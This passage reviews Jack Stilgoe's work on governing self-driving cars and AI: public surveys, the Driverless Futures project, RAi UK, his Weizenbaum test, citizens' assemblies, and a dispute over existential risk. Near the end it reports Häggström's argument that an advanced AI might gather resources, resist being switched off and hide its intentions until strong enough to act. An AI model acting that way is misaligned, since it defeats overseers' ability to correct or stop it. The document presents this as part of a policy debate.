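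He made the same case to policymakers in a 2018 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*. Stilgoe argued that Brown's death was relevant to self-driving cars even though his own car was not really self-driving, because he was one of many drivers misled by hype into acting as if it were. A published response, *How Driverless Cars Think*, supported many of his recommendations, particularly data sharing.

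His case for sharing crash data is stronger than his suggestion that companies should also share what their cars learn about driving. Tesla relied on cameras and radar while many competitors used lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so one company's data might not help another much. Companies also have less reason to collect data if they have to give it away.

### Driverless Futures

Stilgoe then led Driverless Futures, an ESRC-funded project with researchers from UCL, the University of the West of England and City, University of London. The project started in 2018, according to his profile at The Conversation. The interviews began in 2019, and the last survey finished in March 2022. His closest collaborator was Chris Tennant at UCL. Sally Stares and Sandra Vucevic at City worked on the surveys.

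The team interviewed more than 50 developers, researchers and other people with a professional interest in the vehicles. It also drew on a public dialogue that the Department for Transport and Sciencewise had commissioned. About 150 people in five places met over three weekends in 2018 and 2019, and Stilgoe helped to design, run and report on the sessions. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) lists him and Tom Cohen, a transport researcher, as contributors. Participants supported the technology on condition that it was proven safe, its benefits were widely shared, accountability was clear and there were new regulators. One participant accepted that people would learn from accidents but did not want their own family to be harmed in them.

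In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) reported a survey of 4,860 people in the UK in late 2021. Of these, 52 per cent thought companies should develop self-driving technology, but 58 per cent would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle and 55 per cent sharing the road with one. Ninety-one per cent said companies must be able to explain what their vehicles did, and 61 per cent said the vehicles should either be "much safer than the safest human driver" or never cause a serious collision. Most respondents (73 per cent) wanted national governments to regulate the vehicles, though 57 per cent had little or no confidence in governments to do it.

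The researchers put similar questions to 1,890 people in the United States and to 80 "experts", about three-quarters of whom had some role in developing the vehicles. The companion report on the experts, also by Tennant and colleagues, gives these comparisons:

| Statement about self-driving vehicles | UK public | US public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself (agree) | 86% | 78% | 46% |
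| They should be allowed to break the formal rules in some situations (agree) | 17% | 28% | 57% |
| They should not share a stretch of road with human drivers (disagree) | 30% | 36% | 74% |
| They should come in only with clear majority support (agree) | 76% | 70% | 12% |
| The technology companies should regulate them (disagree) | 30% | 25% | 77% |

The last row is surprising because developers often complained about regulation in the interviews, yet the experts were far more opposed than the public to letting companies regulate themselves.

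Some of these figures need care. The public samples came from commercial online panels, and the experts were people the researchers knew or found through specialist forums. The two reports also disagree in places. The UK report gives support for the majority condition as 66 per cent, not 76, and the share of experts rejecting clear labelling as 61 per cent, which is impossible if 46 per cent agreed with it. People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown in a survey. In one set of questions, 41 per cent of UK respondents thought the vehicles would be dangerous for pedestrians and 39 per cent thought they would be safer for pedestrians than human drivers. The gap between the public and the experts on labelling is too wide for these problems to explain, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

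### What "autonomous" vehicles depend on

In *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) used the interviews to question the word "autonomous". Developers had told the public that a car with good enough software could go anywhere without the world having to change. In private, they described many things the car relied on, which Tennant and Stilgoe called its attachments. These included clear white lines, detailed maps, people who label images for training, remote operators and other road users who behave predictably. Most test cars still had a safety driver, and often an engineer as well.

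Developers dealt with these attachments in different ways. Some relied on "brute force", hoping that more data and computing power would let the car handle any road as it is. Others planned to "solve the world one place at a time" by mapping an area closely and keeping the car inside it, as Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, was doing in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. Others wanted to simplify the surroundings, for example with traffic lights that signal to cars or limits on where people may cross the road. One academic in this group thought the vehicles would work only where pedestrians were not allowed.

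Tennant and Stilgoe feared that the public would bear the burden of the simplification. If cities came to depend on vehicles that could not cope with ordinary streets, officials might redesign streets and discipline pedestrians. The interviews are good evidence that developers knew about the problem, but weaker evidence of how it would turn out, because most took place when the industry was retreating from its earlier promises and engineers had good reason to be pessimistic.

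### Counting miles

Stilgoe also used the interviews to compare two ways of arguing that a vehicle is safe. Some developers pointed to numbers, such as miles driven without a serious injury or miles between disengagements. Engineers who had worked on other dangerous machines preferred to start with how the vehicle might fail, what would happen next and where it should not go.

Developers' mileage figures are limited evidence of safety. Driving a hundred miles on an empty desert road shows little about how a car would perform in London. Developers also choose which figures to publish. Google once offered its engineers large bonuses for completing about 100,000 self-driving miles in California, and no law required it to report incidents during those miles. Deaths are so rare per mile that, according to researchers at the RAND Corporation, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without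 one to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

One AI specialist answered the demand for explanations well, telling Stilgoe that people take vaccines without understanding them because the statistics show that they do more good than harm. But vaccine makers must put their products through staged trials that regulators oversee, and Stilgoe was sympathetic to a proposal to approve self-driving vehicles in much the same way. Good statistics can settle a great deal if someone other than the developer decides what to count, but they cannot settle who should bear the remaining risk, or whether people should tolerate the same risk from a luxury car as from a bus for disabled passengers.

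### The trouble with "acceptance"

The public dialogue had "public acceptability" in its title, and the Department for Transport's foreword presented public trust as a condition for getting the full benefits of the technology. Stilgoe and Cohen, who had both worked on the dialogue, came to think this was the wrong way to approach the public. In *Rejecting acceptance* (2021), they criticised a model in which awareness leads to acceptance and acceptance to adoption. This model treats people as future users of a product, when they are also citizens with views on what their streets are for. It is close to the deficit model that Stilgoe had criticised in his thesis. In *The politics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), Stilgoe and Mladenović made a related complaint about ethics, which they thought had focused on narrow questions at the expense of political ones.

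The argument had little visible effect on official language. A later UK government study, *The Great Self-Driving Exploration*, still ended with advice on how to increase public knowledge and ensure an "acceptable introduction". It is reasonable for companies to ask about acceptance, however, since a service without passengers will fail. It is also not obvious what should follow from treating people as citizens. Most British respondents wanted majority support before the vehicles were introduced, but no country held a vote on the car or the mobile phone, and Stilgoe and his colleagues did not show that such a vote would have led to better decisions.

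### *Who's Driving Innovation?*

Stilgoe gave the general version of his argument in a short book, *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020). It opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she wheeled her bicycle across a road. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture as well as its technology. Stilgoe argues that people with particular interests steer technologies, and that they tend to promote the benefits and leave others to discover the harm. He thought Silicon Valley's habit of disrupting first and dealing with the consequences later was a poor model for vehicles that share the road with pedestrians. The book's subtitle refers to a "collaborative state", one that works with companies early to shape what they build.

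A government in this position has the difficult task of promoting an industry and restraining it at the same time. Before Herzberg's death, Arizona had courted self-driving companies with light regulation, which was collaboration in a sense, but not the kind Stilgoe means. His kind needs officials who are expert enough to argue with the companies and independent enough to refuse them. The public's low confidence in governments suggests that many people doubt such officials exist.

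### Does caution cost lives?

The most serious objection to Stilgoe's approach is that delaying self-driving vehicles kills people. More than a million people a year die on the world's roads. Musk told the editor of *Fortune* in 2016 that universal use of Autopilot would have saved about half of them, and later told journalists that if they put people off autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people". Stilgoe answered that Musk was reducing every concern to average risk and ignoring questions of control, fairness and new kinds of accident. This was a fair description, but the better reply was that Musk had no good evidence for his figure. If the figure had been right, Stilgoe's answer would have been weak.

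RAND researchers made the case more carefully in 2017. They calculated that introducing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers and improving them in use would usually save more lives over several decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

There is now better evidence that some self-driving vehicles are safer than human drivers. A 2025 study compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and the mileage was too small to show whether the cars reduce deaths. But the differences are large, and US companies have had to report such crashes to NHTSA since 2021, which makes them harder to hide. Anyone who wants to slow Waymo down on safety grounds now has to account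 for the injuries its cars would probably have prevented.

These results do not transfer to every company. Waymo expanded slowly, within areas it had mapped, so its record is weak evidence about Tesla's. Secrecy can also cause delay. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Sharing data promptly, as Stilgoe had recommended, would have delayed Cruise far less. His case for openness therefore holds up fairly well against the objection, but a general preference for going slowly looks harder to defend than it did in 2018.

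### Britain and the United States

American companies are well ahead in running self-driving services. By the end of 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Musk told investors in 2019 that he was confident Tesla would have robotaxis the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car. State governments have largely decided who may operate, and NHTSA oversees vehicle safety.

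Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, before it had a commercial self-driving service. The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a lower standard than most people in Tennant's survey wanted. It also creates inspectors to investigate incidents and restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it cannot. Both measures address problems that Stilgoe had identified in the Florida crash, though many others had raised them too. The government planned to allow commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Waymo and the British company Wayve both announced plans for London.

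Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reported a poll of more than 1,000 drivers in which 54 per cent said they would not use a fully self-driving car. This figure was similar to the level of discomfort that Tennant and his colleagues had found four years earlier, although the questions and samples differed.

Stilgoe was right that the vehicles would take longer than their promoters claimed, and that "where" would be a more useful question than "when". Waymo still relies on detailed maps, lidar and remote staff. Stilgoe and Tennant judged the software less well. They reported that few people with development experience believed a single neural network could turn camera images directly into steering and braking, but by 2024 Tesla was selling a system built on that principle, for use under a driver's supervision. American cities also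 haven't had to clear pedestrians off the streets for Waymo, but Tennant and Stilgoe expected such demands to grow once a city depended on the vehicles, and none of these cities does yet.

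## Artificial intelligence: public roles and arguments for democratic control

Stilgoe's research on self-driving cars was already research on artificial intelligence (AI), because the cars' software learned to drive from data. Since 2023 he has written about AI more generally, in short opinion pieces for the journal *Science*, and has helped lead a large research programme on it. These pieces draw less on his own fieldwork than his writing on phones, balloons and cars does.

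### Responsible AI UK

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a consortium led by the University of Southampton, researches AI and gives grants to other researchers. UKRI awarded it £31 million in June 2023, according to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* describes a five-year programme funded by UKRI's Technology Missions Fund, with UCL among the universities involved. RAi UK later put UKRI's investment at £35 million and said that over £17 million had gone into projects. The higher total probably includes extra UKRI money for two projects, one on productivity and one on giving the public a voice in AI.

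RAi UK lists Stilgoe as deputy chair for "ecosystem co-ordination" but does not describe his duties alongside the title. The ecosystem is the network of researchers, companies and public bodies that the programme is meant to connect. The programme supports more than 150 researchers, so its results are weak evidence of his own contribution.

RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy by August 2025. These figures come from the researchers themselves and are better evidence of activity than of effect. Members of the RAi UK consortium gave evidence to Parliament's human rights committee, and one of the consortium's white papers argued against copying rich countries' AI rules into poorer ones. In September 2025 RAi UK helped organise the first UK AI Research Symposium, which brought together 340 researchers from 59 institutions.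 A project led from Sheffield Hallam University consulted policing specialists and the public, and used the results to develop 12 principles of accountability and a tool that police forces can use to assess their AI systems. RAi UK planned trials in the health service for 2026.

More than half of the organisations RAi UK has worked with are private companies, including Amazon. This partly addresses Stilgoe's 2014 complaint that public engagement rarely reached companies, though it doesn't give the programme any power over them.

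The programme's aims also conflict somewhat with Stilgoe's writing on trust. RAi UK's plans for 2026 included expanding public engagement "to foster greater understanding and trust in AI", which is close to the deficit model. According to the summary in Experientia's *What does it mean to trust a technology?*, Stilgoe argued in an essay for *Science* that people trust other people, not things, that institutions have to earn trust, and that more trust is not necessarily better. By that standard, a programme that made people trust a badly governed system would have done harm. RAi UK also funds work on bias and on how the public can examine AI for harm, so one sentence about trust should not be given too much weight.

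### Other public roles

The Royal Institution's *Jack Stilgoe* (2022) records that in 2022 he became a trustee of the Institution, a London charity known for its public science lectures. By June of that year he was also a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He had been a trustee of the Orpheus Centre and of Involve, a charity that promotes public participation and whose work running citizens' assemblies is relevant to his later writing. RAi UK's *Professor Jack Stilgoe* still lists the Turing fellowship and the Royal Institution trusteeship, but gives no start date for the fellowship.

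His links with Cambridge are looser. The university's Centre for Climate Repair, whose research includes geoengineering, lists him on its website, but its page *Jack Stilgoe* describes only his jobs elsewhere. The Centre for Science and Policy also has a profile of him. Neither page is evidence of a Cambridge post. The Royal Institution says he has advised parts of the UK government and the European Commission. His advice to government covers emerging technologies, including AI, according to Comma Press' *Jack Stilgoe*.

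### The Weizenbaum test

In "We need a Weizenbaum test for AI" (2023), Stilgoe argued that people should judge AI by its consequences and its value to the public, and that the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 measures the wrong thing. In Turing's test, a person exchanges written messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the person cannot tell which is which.

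The test is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. People confided in the program, which disturbed him. He later argued that computers should not make certain decisions, however capable they became.

IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* gives the essay's six questions, which are roughly these:

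1. Who will benefit from the technology?
2. Who will bear its costs?
3. What will it mean for future generations?
4. What will it do to economies, international security and people's sense of what it is to be human?
5. Can people reverse it?
6. What limits should there be on its use?

Live facial recognition, which some British police forces use, is a reasonable test case. Cameras scan the faces of people in the street, software compares them with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone who appears to match. If this finds wanted people, the police and those people's victims benefit. It mainly harms people stopped because of a false match, and these errors may be more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Everyone else who walks past loses a little privacy. Children who grow up with the cameras may never expect to cross a town centre without being identified, and may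 get used to the idea that a software match can make them a suspect.

A police force could easily stop using facial recognition at first, since it can simply stop sending out its camera vans, but stopping would be harder once the force had reorganised its work around them. The obvious limits concern who may go on a watchlist, how close a match must be before officers act, and whether anyone may be prosecuted on the basis of a match alone.

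PROBabLE Futures, a four-year project funded by RAi UK, studies what happens to uncertain AI results as they pass from the police to prosecutors, courts and probation officers. A match that an officer understood as a probability may look like a fact to a jury. Marion Oswald, who leads the project, thinks that "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time".

Stilgoe's questions are informative, but they do not settle whether the police should use the cameras. Two people could agree on every answer above and still disagree about that. IGC Publishing made this objection to the essay, arguing that a test needs a standard for passing and should give the same result whoever applies it. Stilgoe does not say which answers would count as a pass, and his questions depend on moral judgements that he leaves unstated.

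The objection is right about the word "test", but requiring a test of AI to avoid moral judgements goes too far, because nobody can work out whether a technology is good for the public without making some. The questions are better understood as an agenda for a discussion, and closely resemble those that members of the public had raised in the dialogues behind the responsible innovation framework. The problem of who should take part in the discussion and who decides at the end of it remains.

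### "Politics is rarely that neat"

In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) responded to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had told an American television programme in 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Stilgoe argued that if AI was going to be the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt also believed, it was too important to leave to technology companies. He noted that a very small group of people was making the decisions, and thought that steering AI towards the public interest would take "a large dose of public participation".

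Some companies had noticed the problem themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid for pilot projects called "Democratic Inputs to AI". Its competitor Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on an experiment called "Collective Constitutional AI". Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. For the experiment, about 1,000 Americans voted on possible principles, such as "the AI should not be toxic", and could add their own. One person wanted a principle to stop AI from spreading "Marxist communistic ideology". Anthropic used the results to adjust a version of Claude, which then seemed to show less bias in standard tests.

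Stilgoe welcomed the experiment as an attempt to open up, and thought that Anthropic's use of the word "constitutional" was an admission that building AI is a form of politics. But he had reservations. The companies were asking the public how to design their products, not how governments should regulate them. They also hoped to find a consensus on a single set of human values with which to "align" their systems' behavior, though Stilgoe wrote that politics "is rarely that neat".

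The experiment's method supports Stilgoe's point about consensus. Participants voted on statements separately, and the organisers kept those that people with different outlooks could agree on and dropped the divisive ones. This was a sensible way to write instructions for one chatbot, which cannot follow contradictory principles, but it removed much of the disagreement before Anthropic trained anything. Averaging people's views cannot settle political questions such as whether an AI should give priority to disadvantaged groups.

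His other reservation is less fair to the companies. A company can change its product but cannot pass a law, so the government should fill this gap. It would be more worrying if Anthropic had tried to organise the public's views on how it should be regulated.

Stilgoe's proposed remedy is the citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Unlike participants in Anthropic's exercise, the members have to listen to one another and can change their minds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* sets out the wider case for such groups. If organisers recruit enough people at random, the group can represent the public and draw on its different kinds of knowledge while avoiding the polarisation of ordinary politics. The same essay calls the groups "lossy representations" of the public, like a compressed photograph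 that keeps the main features and loses detail. Such a group can easily leave out minorities with unusual needs.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, makes a similar complaint in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She objects that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide the future of AI without giving anyone else a way to do so. Landemore designs citizens' assemblies, so, like Stilgoe, she has a professional interest in the remedy as well as the problem.

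### AI safety and existential risk

Stilgoe has been sceptical of the attention given to existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some researchers think superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) is one of them. He discussed the subject in *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which exists to reduce such risks. Maynard, a physicist who studies risk at Arizona State University, worried that money spent on a hypothetical superintelligence would not go to nearer problems such as biased algorithms. Stilgoe agreed completely and said the balance was "far too much" towards the speculative and long-term.

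Stilgoe argued that scientists who meet to assess a risk tend to define it as one that needs a scientific solution. In discussions of superintelligence, he said, the answer was normally "more AI not less AI", and it came from engineers instead of politicians. He was more hopeful about the campaign against autonomous weapons because it sought action from the people who control armies, not from the inventors. He also thought that talk of risk left out what happens when a technology works as intended. New technologies tend to benefit the powerful most, and a list of accidents would not include that.

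Stilgoe returned to the subject in *Science* in 2024, in an essay called "Technological risks are not the end of the world". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström quotes the essay's complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden who works mostly on AI safety, pointed out that this was a factual claim that people could check. Attention to one kind of AI risk might take attention from the others, or it might make people take all of them more seriously.

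The early evidence favoured the second possibility. One analysis found that after two widely reported open letters about extreme risks in the spring of 2023, attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially over the rest of the year. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on problems such as bias. Häggström did not think either study was conclusive, since AI was attracting more attention of every kind in 2023, but they are still better evidence than Stilgoe's metaphor.

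Stilgoe's description "more AI not less AI" is also out of date. It fairly described much of the field in 2017, when, as Häggström notes, people who worked on AI safety avoided talk of slowing down for fear of looking like Luddites. But in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had made the podcast, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, a demand for less AI that governments would have needed to enforce.

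The description "speculative and long-term" was also easier to defend in 2017. Häggström reports that estimates of the time until AI might rival humans in the ways that matter fell from decades in 2020 to often less than ten years by 2024. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so Stilgoe's remarks from 2017 and 2024 are a poor guide to what he thinks in late 2026. His post at RAi UK doesn't show what he thinks of government AI safety institutes or the summits that led to the International AI Safety Report, even though RAi UK's chief executive, Sarvapali Ramchurn, was a senior adviser to the report and its international council wants to build links with the institutes.

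### What could a citizens' assembly do?

Schmidt objected that outsiders do not understand AI. Stilgoe had already answered this on the podcast, arguing that decisions about technology are political as well as technical, so knowing how a system works does not give anyone the right to decide what it is for. His argument is convincing for questions like where the police may use facial recognition, but less so when the political choice depends on a technical fact that specialists dispute, such as how soon AI could do most AI research by itself.

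In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and other organisations ran a series of events called the AI Fringe alongside it. The campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to attend the Fringe as the People's Panel on AI. They listened to specialists, discussed the issues and recommended, among other things, giving citizens a central role in governing AI. The panel showed that people without a technical background could follow the debate and come to a view. But 11 people could hardly represent the country, and those willing to give up several days to a public panel were likely to favour public participation.

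Assemblies are also slow, while AI companies release new models every few months. This is a problem for an assembly judging a particular model, but it matters less for lasting questions about liability, surveillance or who should pay when people lose their jobs. Organising the discussion is also not usually the slowest part. The British public dialogue on self-driving vehicles took three weekends, and Parliament passed its law on them more than five years later. An assembly could also practise anticipation, as Stilgoe defined it in the responsible innovation framework, without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

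The lack of power is a more serious weakness. Nobody had to act on the People's Panel's recommendations. Anthropic could choose how much of its experiment to use, and when it released Claude 3 in March 2024 it said it had taken one principle from it, on respect for disability rights. Stilgoe had warned in 2014 that organisations used dialogue to win trust for decisions they had already made. An assembly on AI would need a government that had at least promised to respond to its recommendations in public, and preferably had not yet made up its mind.

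Some work on severe risks needs specialists, whatever the public prefers. Häggström argues that people may soon build machines that are better than humans at what matters for holding power, and that such a machine would be dangerous unless its goals closely matched human values. In his view, almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and it might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. If he is right, specialists have to find out how to detect hidden intentions, which an assembly cannot do by voting.

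An assembly could still say how much risk is acceptable and how much evidence a company must produce before it releases a model. Putting lay members on expert committees, which Stilgoe praised in 2010, looks more suitable for the technical work. Neither arrangement guarantees that the public will share his priorities, and an assembly that heard both Häggström and Stilgoe might well decide that extinction deserves more attention.
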